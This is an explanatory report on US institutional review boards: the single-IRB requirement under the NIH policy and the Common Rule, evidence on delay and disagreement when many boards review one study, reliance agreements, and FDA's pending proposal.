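# Single and competing ethics review: the US single IRB mandate, commercial IRBs, and lessons for AI research access

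## What is an IRB, and how can review be both single and competitive?

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human participants before it starts and oversees it afterwards. Many American universities and hospitals run their own. Other IRBs are independent, meaning they don't belong to an institution that conducts or sponsors research. They include both nonprofit and for-profit organizations, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) plan to speed up early clinical trials. A commercial IRB is an independent IRB that runs for profit and charges fees to those whose studies it reviews.

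For decades, a study carried out at more than one institution (a multisite study) was often reviewed by a separate board at each. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began requiring most of the multisite studies it supports to use one IRB for all US sites, and federal funders more broadly did the same in 2020. Different studies can still use different boards, so many boards can compete to supply the single review.

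### The board and its powers

Most of an IRB's duties come from the Common Rule, a regulation that federal departments share and HHS codifies at 45 CFR 46. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) reproduces the current version, which requires a board to have at least five members of varying backgrounds. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns, and at least one mainly nonscientific ones. At least one must have no personal or immediate-family tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may give the board information but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board can call in outside specialists, who do not vote.

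A study that needs a full meeting can go ahead only if a majority of the members attend, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present vote for it. The member from outside the institution does not have to attend. On a board of five, three members make a quorum, and two of them can approve a study.

The board may approve a study, require changes as a condition of approval, or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give the investigator written reasons and a chance to respond. Its authority continues once the research begins, and it can send someone to observe the research or the consent process. If a study needed review at a full board meeting, the board must review it again at least once a year until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains. The board can suspend or end its approval if the researchers depart from its requirements or if participants suffer unexpected serious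 harm, and must then promptly tell the investigator, the institution and the federal department concerned.

The institution's officials may still reject a study that the IRB has approved, perhaps because the hospital lacks the staff for it, but they may not allow a study that no IRB has approved.

### What the board has to decide

To approve a study, the board must find that it meets every criterion that applies. Risks to participants must be as low as sound research design allows, and where possible, researchers should use procedures that patients would undergo anyway for their own care. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefits participants can expect and to the importance of the knowledge likely to result. Researchers must select participants equitably. They must also seek and document informed consent, unless the board has the authority to waive the requirement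 and does so. Where appropriate, the study plan must include safety monitoring and privacy protections. Studies likely to involve people vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children or prisoners, need additional safeguards.

Under the Common Rule, a board weighing a study's risks against its benefits should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. The board is responsible for the people in the study, not for everyone the findings might later affect.

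Much here depends on words like "reasonable", "equitable" and "appropriate", and the rule provides no scale for measuring them. Two conscientious boards can therefore read the same protocol (the written plan of a study) and reach different conclusions without either breaking the rule.

### Exempt, expedited and full-board review

Not every study goes to a board meeting. Most of the Common Rule's requirements do not apply to exempt research, which includes research on normal classroom practice, taste tests of wholesome food, and surveys or interviews of adults whose answers could not readily be traced to them or would not harm them if disclosed. For some exempt studies that record identities, a board may have to conduct a limited review, which covers only whether privacy and confidentiality are adequately protected.

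Expedited review is for research that poses no more than minimal risk, meaning that the expected harm or discomfort is no greater, and no more likely, than in daily life or a routine examination. HHS publishes a list of the kinds of research that qualify. The board's chair, or one or more experienced members the chair picks, can decide without a meeting. They may approve the research or ask for changes, but only the full board can refuse it. Minor changes to a study already under way can also get expedited review.

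Everything else, ordinarily including a first trial of a new drug, goes to the full board. "Expedited" describes who does the review and sets no deadline, so an expedited review can take longer than a full-board review. The single-IRB requirement covers expedited and full-board research, but not exempt research.

### Two sets of rules and three agencies

The Common Rule applies to human research that a participating federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise makes subject to the rule. These departments and agencies include HHS, the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules, at 21 CFR 56, for clinical studies of the drugs, devices and other products it regulates, whoever funds them. An NIH-funded trial of a new drug falls under both sets of rules. If a company alone funds the trial, usually only the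 FDA's rules apply. A privately funded study of how people remember faces may fall under neither, though state law or a university's own policy can still call for review.

Three bodies within HHS matter most here. NIH funds research and can attach conditions to its money, including its single-IRB policy. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) administers the Common Rule for HHS. It holds the written assurances of compliance that institutions must give before a federal department may support their nonexempt human research. It also receives reports of serious noncompliance and of unexpected problems that put people at risk, issues guidance, and decides which kinds of HHS-funded research may depart from single review. The FDA decides whether trials of new products may proceed and whether the products may reach the market, and it oversees the IRBs that review those trials. An IRB that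 suspends such a trial must tell the FDA, under a provision printed with the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB records* (2011).

Federal agencies write the criteria for ethics review and check compliance, and some run their own IRBs. For most studies, though, a committee at a hospital, university or independent organization judges the protocol against those criteria.

### How a study at 20 hospitals could need 20 approvals

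IRBs began at the institutions where research was done. In 1978 a national commission published the Belmont Report, which named respect for persons, beneficence and justice as the principles for research on human beings. HHS says it expanded its own regulations in the years around the report. The FDA's IRB rules followed in 1981 and the Common Rule in 1991. According to Medtech Insight's *NIH Proposes Using Single IRB to Streamline Research*, NIH noted when it proposed its single-IRB policy in December 2014 that most clinical research took place at a single institution when such protections began. A study at one hospital with one board involved no duplicate review.

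Hahn, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) write in *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* that institutions across the country set up thousands of local IRBs over some 40 years, and multisite trials became common in the same period. If each site's board reviewed the whole study, a trial at 20 hospitals needed 20 approvals of essentially the same protocol.

Federal law seldom required each site to conduct its own review. The FDA's 1981 rules, in the *Cooperative research* section of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, let institutions review jointly or rely on another qualified IRB. The Common Rule of 1991 allowed the same if the head of the federal department agreed, and the Justice Department's version, in the *Cooperative research* section of title 28, still has that wording. Medical devices were the exception. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research*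 (2022) explains that the statute required a *local* committee to review device trials until the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. That requirement ruled out a single board for all sites.

FDA's *Cooperative Research* (1998), an information sheet for IRBs and investigators, describes how a hospital could rely on another institution's IRB for both initial and continuing review. The hospital agreed to abide by that IRB's decisions and remained responsible for ensuring that research on its own premises complied with them. The reviewing IRB had to consider the hospital's facilities and the attitudes of the surrounding community. The two institutions put the division of duties in writing, sometimes only in a letter. This agreement is now called a reliance agreement, and the hospital that accepts the outside review is called the relying institution.

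Central review was permitted but not widely used. In 2006 the FDA issued guidance encouraging it, but local boards still varied in their willingness to defer to another board. In 2010 the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, which brings together regulators, companies and research institutions, began studying why, through a literature review, interviews with institutions and expert meetings. Hahn and colleagues, who took part in this work, report three main obstacles. First, people meant different things by a single IRB. Second, they confused the board's duty to review the ethics of a study with the institution's other legal duties, so giving up the review looked like giving up control of everything else. Third, few of them had ever tried using a single IRB.

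Site-by-site review is still lawful for much privately funded research. In 2022 the FDA proposed to require single review for the multisite trials it regulates, but the 1981 wording, which allows single review but does not require it, was still in force in February 2026. Later that year HHS described the agency as "considering rulemaking".

### How many reviews, and how many reviewers?

People discussing single review often confuse how many reviews a study needs with how many reviewers an applicant can choose from. The applicant may be the investigator, the lead institution or the sponsor (the company or body that initiates a study and usually pays for it).

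The terms "single IRB" and "central IRB" are worth distinguishing, although the FDA's 2022 proposal treats them as interchangeable. A single IRB is the one board whose review counts for all the US sites of a given study, and any qualified board can fill that role. A central IRB is a standing board that reviews for many institutions, whether a government, a research network or a company runs it. A university's board can serve as the single IRB for one study without being a central IRB. If a central IRB reviews a trial for one hospital while the other 19 hospitals use their own boards, the trial has no single IRB.

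Four arrangements result.

| Arrangement | Reviews one study needs | Applicant's choice of board | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many local reviews | One at each site | None at a given site, unless the site agrees to rely on another board | Privately funded trials in which every hospital uses its own IRB |
| One review by a board the applicant chooses | One | Several boards | Federally funded studies in which the lead institution proposes the IRB and the funder accepts it |
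| One review by a board assigned to the study | One | None, though many boards exist | Federally funded studies for which the agency names the IRB |
| One review by the only board there is | One | None, because no other board exists | Nowhere in the US at national scale; a hospital system that accepts only its own IRB comes close for studies within its walls |

The US mandate moved most federally funded multisite studies out of the first row but did not choose between the second and the third. Under the Common Rule, the federal agency that supports or conducts the research identifies the reviewing board, or the lead institution proposes one and the agency accepts it. The rule does not reserve the work for any type of board. Hahn and colleagues list another institution's IRB, a federal IRB and an independent IRB as candidates, and describe a checklist for institutions and sponsors choosing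 among them. OHRP's draft guidance of July 2022, HHS's *Use of a Single Institutional Review Board for Cooperative Research*, concentrates on what a single IRB should be able to do, such as following the research at many institutions, managing different versions of the consent form and applying state law. It has no requirement about who owns the board or whether it makes a profit.

The one-review requirement applies only to reviews with legal effect. HHS confirms in the same guidance that a hospital may also put a study through its own IRB, although that extra review has no regulatory status. A site that dislikes the single IRB's decision can decline to take part, but it can no longer substitute its own board's approval for the single IRB's.

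The single IRB mandate made the choice of board more important while leaving that choice largely open. When a trial needs 20 approvals, its sponsor gains little by finding one lenient board, because the other 19 still have to agree. When one approval covers every site, the choice of board can decide the ethics review of the whole study.

The arguments divide in the same way. Delay, cost and repeated work are reasons to have fewer reviews, but they have no bearing on whether applicants should choose the reviewer. The fear that a board will go easy on applicants who can take their business elsewhere is a reason to restrict that choice, and someone can share it while also thinking that 20 reviews are absurd. A federal funder with this fear could act on it for its own studies without a new regulation, since the Common Rule already allows it to name the board.

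## How much did separate reviews of the same study delay it and disagree?

By the time NIH proposed its single-IRB policy in 2014, several research teams had published accounts of sending one protocol to many boards. *Single-Minded Research Review* (Wolinetz and Collins, 2017), an editorial on the policy, opens with one of these accounts, about a study of doctors' bonuses that spent more than two years waiting for permission. Collins was director of NIH when the editorial was published.

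### The hypertension study

Laura Petersen directed a health services research center for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in Houston. She wanted to find out whether financial bonuses would lead VA medical centers to more closely follow guidelines for treating high blood pressure. Medicare already paid such bonuses, but few studies had tested whether they worked. Her team planned to assign medical centers to four groups, with bonuses going to physicians, to groups of providers, to both or to no one.

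The team needed approval at 17 sites. Wolinetz and Collins put the total at 115 submissions over 27 months, or nearly seven per board. In *Quality improvement study hampered by IRB concerns*, an interview in the trade press, Petersen estimated that the staff time cost nearly $170,000, or about $10,000 a site. The estimate excluded her salary and those of the lead investigators at the sites.

Petersen, Simpson and colleagues (2012), in *How Variability in the IRB Review Process Impacts Minimal-Risk Multisite Health Services*, treated the review of one protocol by several boards as a natural experiment. Because every board received the same protocol, differences in the protocol could not explain why their responses differed.

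Fourteen sites eventually approved the study. All classed it as minimal risk, and one used expedited review. Petersen's own board had no objection, but some boards objected to the bonuses. One wrote that it was unethical to pay people for doing what was already expected of them. Another asked whether the payments were legal and compared them to finder's fees.

The research subjects were physicians and their institutions, but some boards also wanted patients to be told about the study. The team offered to put up flyers in the clinics. One board insisted on notifying each patient individually. The investigators feared this would bias the results and might reveal which physicians were taking part. That board finally refused the study because it considered the risk to patients with hypertension too great. Petersen asked how following a long-standing national guideline could put those patients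 at risk.

The reviews also changed what the study could show. The sites remaining when it began were disproportionately academic centers and specialty hospitals, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. Petersen had wanted results that also applied to rural and community hospitals, where much care takes place and evidence is scarce.

She blamed much of the trouble on the boards' inexperience. She thought many of them rarely saw research on how hospitals deliver care, and could have consulted health services researchers or statisticians, as they would consult experts for any other specialized study.

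### What the boards disagreed about

Boards reviewing the same protocol disagreed about what level of review it needed, what to tell participants, how participants should consent, how risky the study was, and whether it should go ahead.

IRBs often disagreed about the level of review a study needed. According to Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, McWilliams and colleagues reported in a 2003 paper that they had submitted one genetic epidemiology study to 31 IRBs. Seven gave it expedited review and 24 sent it to the full board, though the level of review doesn't necessarily change what happens to participants.

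Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed the approval of STAR-2, a study in which nurses at 14 hospitals used pocket cards to record everyday failures in how their units ran. The coordinating university's board had accepted verbal consent, but 12 of the 14 hospitals required a consent form, according to the paper's results (the figure in its abstract is 11). The reasons for and against a form depend little on where a hospital is. The nurses' reports were anonymous, so a signed form could create a record of who had taken part, but a board might still prefer one as proof that nobody had pressured the nurses to participate.

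The 31 boards in the genetic study rated its risk anywhere from minimal to high. The Petrie-Flom Center also describes a study by Green and colleagues (2006) at VA sites. Twelve sites asked for provisions that directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. About three-quarters of the sites required at least one resubmission, and 15 percent required three or more. Green's team spent 4,680 hours of staff time on the review process, more than two years of full-time work for one person.

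Outright refusal was rarer in these accounts. One of Petersen's 17 boards refused, and none of the 14 hospitals in STAR-2 did. If the board that refused Petersen had been the single IRB, it could have stopped the whole trial, while her own board might have approved it easily. Single review hides such disagreement without resolving it, because only one board decides.

### Which differences were really local?

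*Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (Silberman and Kahn, 2011) describes researchers' complaint that IRB review is burdensome when it imposes costs without adding to participants' protection. A disagreement between boards isn't necessarily a burden in this sense. For example, a consent form in a state with its own genetic privacy law may need a paragraph that would be out of place elsewhere.

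The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises HHS, listed such differences in its 2015 *Recommendations Regarding the Draft NIH Policy*. They included state laws on the age of majority and on who may consent for a patient who cannot, cultural norms among the people a study hopes to recruit, the local research team's experience, and hospitals' policies on compensating injured participants. SACHRP thought some of the variation between sites was principled and some arbitrary.

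Little of the disagreement in the hypertension study fits that list. All the sites belonged to one federal health system and were asked to follow the same national guideline in the trial. Boards could reasonably ask whether it is ethical to pay doctors for meeting that guideline, but the answer shouldn't change from one VA hospital to the next. The boards that wanted patients notified had a better argument, since a bonus might influence how doctors treat their patients, but that would also be true at every site.

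The genetic study is less clear-cut because state law could account for some differences in its consent forms, and a site with inexperienced researchers might reasonably want closer supervision. But these local differences seem unlikely to explain why the same study was rated minimal risk at one site and high risk at another. The published counts don't separate demands that had a local reason from those that didn't, so we can't tell from them how much of the variation was arbitrary.

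A concern raised during local review can also apply at every site. In STAR-2, boards considered what role supervisors would play in obtaining consent from nurses who worked under them. The research team and the sites agreed that supervisors would take no part, and would leave the room if researchers sought consent at a staff meeting. The team then added this to the study instructions. The protection is sensible at any hospital, which is an argument for listening to more than one board, but one example can't show whether extra reviews generally catch extra dangers.

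### How long did a typical review take?

Petersen's team needed 27 months to get through 17 boards, but that total doesn't show how long any one board took. STAR-2 is more useful here because Patel and colleagues timed the review and the steps before and after it. Their network sent every hospital the same kit on the same day, with a protocol, a sample consent form and suggested answers to the questions on an IRB application, based on what the coordinating university's board had already approved. The hospitals then took an average of 45.1 business days to submit the study to their boards. Approval took another 14.3 business days, about three weeks, and the hospitals needed a further 29.9 business days to begin.

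These averages add up to about 89 business days, and the wait for the board's decision accounts for 16 percent of that total. Twelve hospitals got approval through expedited review and two through a full board, and the boards required no resubmissions. University and hospital boards took about equally long. The hospitals could have relied on the coordinating university's board instead of reviewing the study separately, but only one accepted the offer.

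Separate reviews may have been responsible for more than 16 percent of the time, because 13 sites also had to prepare an application for a separate review. But two hospitals were late because they were busy with other things, such as accreditation visits. Without those two hospitals, the average time to submission falls to 33 days. The network had also planned for hospitals to start in three waves, so some of the waiting may reflect the schedule.

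STAR-2 was also an easy case because it involved no patients, posed little risk, and had a coordinating center to answer the boards' questions. Patel and colleagues credit the kit for much of the speed, but they had no comparison group of hospitals without one.

Measured approval times also depend on when measurement begins. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* describes eMERGE, a research network whose sites were preparing to give participants their genetic results. The sites spent an average of 100 days preparing their submissions and 39 business days waiting for approval. The quickest approval, at Partners, came after several years of meetings that included the IRB's leaders, and the approval time doesn't count those meetings.

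### What slowed the University of California

Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues worked with the University of California's IRB directors to find out why some approvals take longer than others. Their 2017 paper, *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, analyzed 807 drug and device trials at five campuses that were submitted and approved during 2014.

Much of the difference came from reviews by other committees. A biosafety committee, for example, checks research involving hazardous biological material, and a coverage analysis determines which of a trial's costs a hospital may bill to patients' insurers. The median approval took 58 days at three campuses, where 15 percent of trials needed three or more of these extra reviews, and 85 days at the other two, where half did. The gap remained when Caligiuri and colleagues looked only at large multisite trials in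 the last stage of testing before regulatory approval. All the campuses worked under the same university policies, but the researchers suspected that the campuses were interpreting them differently.

Review times also depended on the committee. Three of the 15 committees handled 30 percent of the studies in that comparison but accounted for 82 percent of the unusually slow committee reviews. Their median review took 57 days, compared with 28.5 for the other committees. Approval was also slower where each staff member handled more protocols and faster where more of the staff held a professional certification, but accreditation made no difference to speed.

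Caligiuri and colleagues did not measure how good the reviews were, and they point out that a delay can be entirely appropriate if a protocol needs fixing. Their sample left out any trial still waiting for approval at the end of 2014, so a trial submitted in September was included only if its approval took less than four months. Median approval time fell from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 in the third. They attribute the drop to monthly feedback, but the exclusion of pending trials may explain part of it.

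### Was the IRB really the bottleneck?

SACHRP had made a similar case in April 2015, when it advised against mandatory single review for NIH's multisite studies. It wrote that "substantial experience" suggested IRB review added only modestly, if at all, to the time between conceiving a project and recruiting participants. Radiation safety, pharmacy, billing and contract offices also had to deal with a new study, and changing the IRB would not make them faster. O'Rourke likewise says in the National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies* that a single IRB simplifies only part of the process.

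SACHRP cited no data for its claim about delay, but it criticized NIH's claim of lower costs for relying on a single 2010 paper, which was about a national cancer board rather than one institution reviewing for another. Both sides had little evidence. To get more, SACHRP wanted NIH to fund research on single review, publish what the agency had learned from networks already using it, and offer extra money to researchers who volunteered to try it.

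Some evidence supports SACHRP's view. Caligiuri and colleagues cite an analysis of 218 trials at a cancer center and its affiliates, in which IRB approval took less than a quarter of the time needed to open a trial. Central review is also not always quicker. The European boards in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* took a median of 138 days for central approval and 50 days for local approval.

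But averages for single reviews understate the delay for a study that needs many of them. If a trial can't start until every site has approval, it has to wait for the slowest board. At the University of California, the median review took 63 days, but a quarter of multisite studies took more than 96 days to approve. If 20 boards had that same spread of approval times and worked independently, the chance that all 20 would finish within 96 days would be 0.75 to the 20th power, or about 0.3 percent. A trial that can open at each site as soon as that site is ready is delayed much less.

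### Why the worst cases may not be typical

Wolinetz and Collins mention worse cases than Petersen's, including eight years of negotiations with several IRBs over minimal-risk health services research. Editorials arguing for reform naturally use memorable cases like this, but the cases don't show how often such delays happened. A team that lost two years to reviews has more reason to write a paper about it, and more correspondence to analyze, than a team that got 20 approvals in a month.

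Many of these papers also concern health services research, including Petersen's trial and Green's study. *Variations among institutional review board reviews in a multisite health services research study*, by Dziak, Anderson and colleagues, used application records from a telephone survey of 3,000 people across 15 primary care sites. Boards accustomed to drug trials may find such studies unusually confusing. If Petersen is right that inexperience caused much of her trouble, a routine drug trial might have had less.

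The less alarming evidence is also biased. Studies abandoned before approval have no approval date, so averages like California's exclude them. Patel and colleagues belonged to the network whose kit they praised and had good reason to publish a success.

Selective publication casts more doubt on the reported delays than on the disagreements. Estimating how long studies usually waited requires a representative sample, which these papers don't provide. In the genetic study, 31 boards reviewed the same protocol, and their risk ratings would vary just as widely even if every other multisite study had gone smoothly.

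## What do the NIH policy and the Common Rule require, and what work stays at each site?

Federal rules had let hospitals share a review board for decades, but few did. In July 2011 OHRP began the process that would make sharing mandatory for most federally funded research by publishing early ideas for revising the Common Rule, including its provisions on multisite studies, and inviting comments. A formal proposal followed in 2015 and the final rule in January 2017. Serdoz, Edwards and colleagues (2022), who belong to a Vanderbilt University Medical Center team that builds software for single review, trace this history in *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)*.

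In December 2014, NIH drafted a policy for the studies it funds. It completed the policy in June 2016, seven months before the Common Rule revision was final. A few commenters had asked NIH to wait for the revision, while others praised it for going ahead.

### Mandate or incentive?

NIH received 167 comments on its draft policy. In the notice announcing the final policy, NIH (2016) summarized the arguments but did not count how many commenters made each one. Individual researchers, scientific societies and patient groups mostly favored the mandate. Researchers complained that every site had its own submission requirements, and that separate boards could demand changes that made a study run differently across sites. More often, they wrote, the boards only changed the consent form's style or added wording to protect the institution from liability.

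Most of the opposition came from universities, IRBs and the organizations that represent them. Many shared NIH's goal but wanted the agency to encourage reliance on a single IRB instead of making it a condition of funding. NIH could, for example, give extra money to grants that used one, or try the idea on a small scale first. SACHRP had given HHS similar advice in 2015.

They objected that an outside board would have to find out how competent an investigator is and whether he or she has a conflict of interest, which a hospital's own board may already know. They also objected to the workload. If every study could have a different single IRB, a hospital might end up dealing with hundreds of them, each with its own agreement and procedures.

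The argument for a mandate was that voluntary reliance had achieved little. In 2017 the Common Rule departments wrote that encouragement alone would "fail to yield substantive positive change in the system", and FDA later quoted and endorsed this judgment. They had some evidence, such as the STAR-2 nursing study, in which only one of 14 hospitals accepted an offer to rely on the coordinating university's board. But the universities were asking NIH to pay for reliance, and we can't tell from the poor record of unpaid reliance whether paying would have worked.

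Several supporters of single review wanted NIH to set up one central IRB for all multisite research, like the National Cancer Institute's board for cancer trials. They argued that this would put large and small institutions on an equal footing, since many lacked the resources to review studies for other institutions. NIH instead asked each applicant to propose a board, so boards could compete for the work.

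NIH changed some details, limiting the policy to studies in which the sites follow the same protocol, agreeing to consider exceptions for any compelling reason, and letting grants cover justified extra costs. It also postponed the start more than once, from 25 May 2017 to 25 January 2018. Section 46.114 of the Common Rule made single review compulsory from 20 January 2020, a year after most of the revised rule took effect.

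### "Same protocol" and "cooperative research"

The NIH policy applies when more than one US site follows the same protocol. The Common Rule applies to cooperative research, meaning research that involves more than one institution, even if the institutions do different work. HHS gives the example of a project where one institution obtains consent, another performs the research procedures and a third does the laboratory analyses. The Common Rule would cover that project, but the NIH policy would not.

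| | NIH policy | Common Rule, section 46.114 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies covered | NIH-funded nonexempt studies in which more than one US site follows the same protocol, except those under career development, training or fellowship awards | Nonexempt studies that a federal department conducts or supports at more than one US institution, whether or not the institutions do the same work |
| Start | Grant applications due on or after 25 January 2018 | 20 January 2020 |
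| Exceptions | A federal, state or tribal law, regulation or policy prohibits single review, or NIH accepts another compelling justification | A law, including tribal law, requires more than one review, or the department determines and documents that single review does not suit the context |
| Who selects the single IRB | The applicant, who must resolve any questions with the NIH institute funding the study | The department, or the lead institution if the department accepts its proposal |
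| Who pays | The grant can cover justified extra costs, but not a duplicate review at a site | Not specified |

The last row was contentious. Universities often paid for their IRBs out of indirect costs, the part of a grant that covers general overheads. Several commenters called the draft policy an unfunded mandate, and many feared that paying an outside board from the same funds would leave too little for the compliance work that remained at each site. Most of those who addressed the question preferred to charge the extra expense to the study as a direct cost. NIH allowed this if the institution could justify the expense and accounted for it consistently.

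### Can a study still get an exception?

A new NIH-funded study in which several hospitals follow one protocol usually falls under both rules, and an exception to one does not exempt it from the other. NIH can waive its own policy, but its web page *Single IRB for Multi-Site or Cooperative Research*, updated in July 2026, describes exceptions as rare and rules out cost as a justification. NIH will not consider a request if the study is also subject to the Common Rule's single-review requirement. The exception for "compelling justification" that NIH offered universities in 2016 is therefore of little use to new studies.

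OHRP decides on discretionary exceptions to the Common Rule requirement for research that HHS funds or conducts. So far it has made them for classes of research, not individual studies. OHRP's *Single IRB Exception Determinations* lists two exceptions. The first, from November 2019, eased the transition to the single IRB requirement. HHS explained at the time that the revised Common Rule covered studies approved since 21 January 2019, and that all of them would need a single IRB from January 2020, even if several boards had originally approved them. The exception let institutions in some of these studies keep using multiple boards.

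In October 2020, OHRP made a second exception for studies that were ongoing or first reviewed during the COVID-19 emergency, if relying on a single IRB would be impractical and the HHS division funding the study agreed. The exception lasts as long as the study does, but NIH could no longer approve it for more studies once the emergency ended in May 2023. In August 2026, OHRP still listed only these two exceptions.

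If two departments fund the same study, either can make an exception, but only for institutions under its own jurisdiction. In an example from HHS, an agency that funds every site can excuse them all, while an agency that only owns one participating hospital can excuse just that hospital.

The Common Rule's single-review requirement automatically doesn't apply when a law requires more than one review, including a law passed by the governing body of an American Indian or Alaska Native tribe. A tribe can therefore preserve its own board's review by passing a law, but a university policy doesn't qualify for this exception. Tribal representatives had told NIH that reviewers needed firsthand knowledge of tribal customs and values, and had supported exceptions as a way of respecting tribal sovereignty.

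### A ten-site study, step by step

Suppose a university wants to compare two exercise programs for people recovering from a hip fracture. Its own hospital and nine others, spread over six states, will follow the same protocol. NIH will fund the study, so both the NIH policy and the Common Rule apply.

The university must first choose a board, which could be its own, another hospital's or an independent one. NIH originally wanted a plan for single review in every grant application. Now the university only has to budget for the review and name the board before NIH makes the award. The scientists who score the application do not assess the choice of board. Commenters had suggested criteria such as a good compliance record, relevant expertise and enough staff to communicate with every site, but NIH left it to the applicant to make sure the board is qualified.

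The nine other hospitals then agree to rely on the board. Under the Common Rule, each hospital and the organization that runs the board must document this reliance and each side's responsibilities. They can do so in a contract, an institution-wide policy or the protocol itself. The agreement may settle who reports serious incidents to OHRP, who audits the research, who handles participants' complaints and who is liable.

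To avoid negotiating nine separate contracts, the hospitals can use SMART IRB, a standard reliance agreement that institutions join once and can then apply to many studies. Serdoz and colleagues reported in 2022 that more than 900 institutions had joined. The agreement sets out most duties, but the board and the hospitals still have to settle certain terms for each study, including insurance and indemnification (who covers the other's legal losses).

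They can do this on IREx, the Vanderbilt team's web platform, which NIH has funded since 2011. The board enters the terms it prefers, and each hospital accepts them or requests changes. When they agree, the platform emails both a letter of reliance. Hospitals typically accepted within two days of opening a study on the platform. IREx works with SMART IRB or any other reliance agreement, but is not one itself. By 2022, 35 reviewing boards and 415 sites were using it for more than 400 studies.

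Next, the board reviews the protocol and the university hospital's part in the study, as any IRB would. On IREx, the lead site's approval took a median of 33 days. The university then sends the approved protocol and a template consent form to the other nine hospitals.

Each of these hospitals now has to describe its local context. On IREx, this takes three forms:

- An institutional profile contains facts that rarely change, such as the state's age of majority and the hospital's standard wording on compensation for injury. The hospital fills it in once and reuses it.
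- The hospital's research office completes a survey about the particular study, covering matters such as conflicts of interest and staff qualifications.
- The local investigator reports anything the site will do differently from the protocol. One hospital might, for example, hold its exercise classes at a separate rehabilitation center.

HHS says in its draft guidance that the board needs only the local information about a hospital that bears on the criteria for approval. If all the patients can consent for themselves, for instance, the board may not need to know who could legally consent for them in each of the six states. The board can also invite someone who knows a particular community to its meeting.

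The board then approves each hospital's participation. Serdoz and colleagues report that this took a median of 12 days once the board had the hospital's submission, but in 2020 a median of 108 days passed between the lead site's approval and another site's submission. Hospital research offices documented their local reviews in a median of 17 days, and lead teams needed a median of 16 to prepare a submission. Serdoz and colleagues suspect that local study teams spent much of the remaining time working through their own hospitals' procedures. The figures cover only users of one platform, and the medians come from different groups of sites, so they can't be reliably added together. But they suggest that the single IRB was seldom the slowest part of the process.

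If recruitment is slow, the university may want to add an eleventh hospital. The new hospital joins the reliance agreement and supplies its local information. The board then decides whether to approve it as a site, but doesn't have to review the whole protocol again.

Involving two offices can confuse investigators about when a site may start. Serdoz and colleagues had heard of investigators who began a study as soon as their own hospital finished its paperwork, unaware that they still needed the single IRB's approval. Others had gone straight to the single IRB without involving their hospital's research office. These are anecdotes, and nobody knows how common such mistakes are. Under the older system, though, an investigator made only one submission, to the hospital's own board.

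Once the study is running, the hospitals report unexpected problems to the single IRB. Suppose a patient at one hospital falls during an exercise and breaks a wrist. The board can look for similar falls at the other sites and, if necessary, change the protocol for all ten at once. With separate reviews, the other nine boards might have to review a change that one board required.

FDA cites a study of the National Cancer Institute's central board that measured how quickly sites reopened trials after a temporary closure for a major protocol change. Sites affiliated with the central board took less than 48 hours on average, while sites that used their own boards took 40.5 days. Other differences between the sites may explain part of the gap.

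### What a relying institution must still do

A hospital that relies on another board gives up the ethics review that the Common Rule requires, but the rule still makes it responsible for safeguarding the rights and welfare of the people in the study. Under the NIH policy, it must still:

- obtain participants' informed consent;
- make sure that its staff carry out the approved protocol;
- give the single IRB the information it needs about local context and state law;
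- report unexpected problems and the study's progress to the single IRB.

The hospital also keeps its other reviews, such as those for radiation safety and billing. It still has to check investigators' training and conflicts of interest, and many hospitals audit studies after approval. Some duties can be handled by either the hospital or the single IRB. For example, either can act as the privacy board, which decides whether researchers can use identifiable medical records without each patient's authorization.

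Many hospitals had given their IRBs some of this other work. Opponents of the NIH policy argued that these tasks had become so intertwined with the ethics review that removing the review would disrupt a system of checks and balances. Supporters thought separating the two would let boards concentrate on protecting participants instead of the institution's finances and reputation. Either way, the hospital still needs a research office with enough staff to do the work, so universities worried about losing the money that paid for it.

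### What about trials the government doesn't fund?

Neither mandate covers a drug trial that a company pays for, and industry conducts and supports most multisite trials of FDA-regulated products. In September 2022 FDA proposed to require a single IRB for these trials too, with four exceptions:

- trials for which a law requires more than one review;
- trials of highly specialized products that only a few experts at scattered hospitals know how to use, if none of those hospitals' boards can serve as the single IRB;
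- studies of drugs already on the market that don't need FDA's permission to begin;
- certain lower-risk device studies.

The last two exceptions reflect FDA's doubt that setting up reliance agreements is worth the work for low-risk studies that aren't meant to bring a new product to market. FDA also asked whether to exempt studies with few sites. SACHRP had suggested a threshold of five or fewer, and FDA requested data on how the value of single review changes with the number of sites.

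FDA did not propose a rule on who should choose the board. The Common Rule can give that decision to the department funding the study, but most trials that FDA regulates have no such department. FDA added that it knew of no difficulties in choosing boards that would justify such a rule. Those running the trial, including its sponsor, would therefore make the choice.

FDA's main estimate was that the rule would save $453 million a year and cost $78 million a year, averaged over ten years. Its range for net savings was $87 million to $882 million a year, but that range pairs the lowest savings with the lowest costs and the highest with the highest. If savings were at the bottom of FDA's range and costs at the top, the rule would cost about $17 million a year more than it saved.

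Commenters on FDA's proposals asked for more flexibility and closer alignment with the Common Rule, according to RAPS, a regulatory affairs professional society. FDA then left the single-IRB proposal pending for more than three years.

On 22 June 2026 HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer, its plan to speed up early clinical trials. In the plan, HHS criticizes repeated reviews of the same protocol as a burden with no corresponding benefit to participants. It says FDA "is considering rulemaking" to require a single IRB, which is a weaker commitment than a promise to finish the 2022 rule. NIH is to improve SMART IRB and expand its use.

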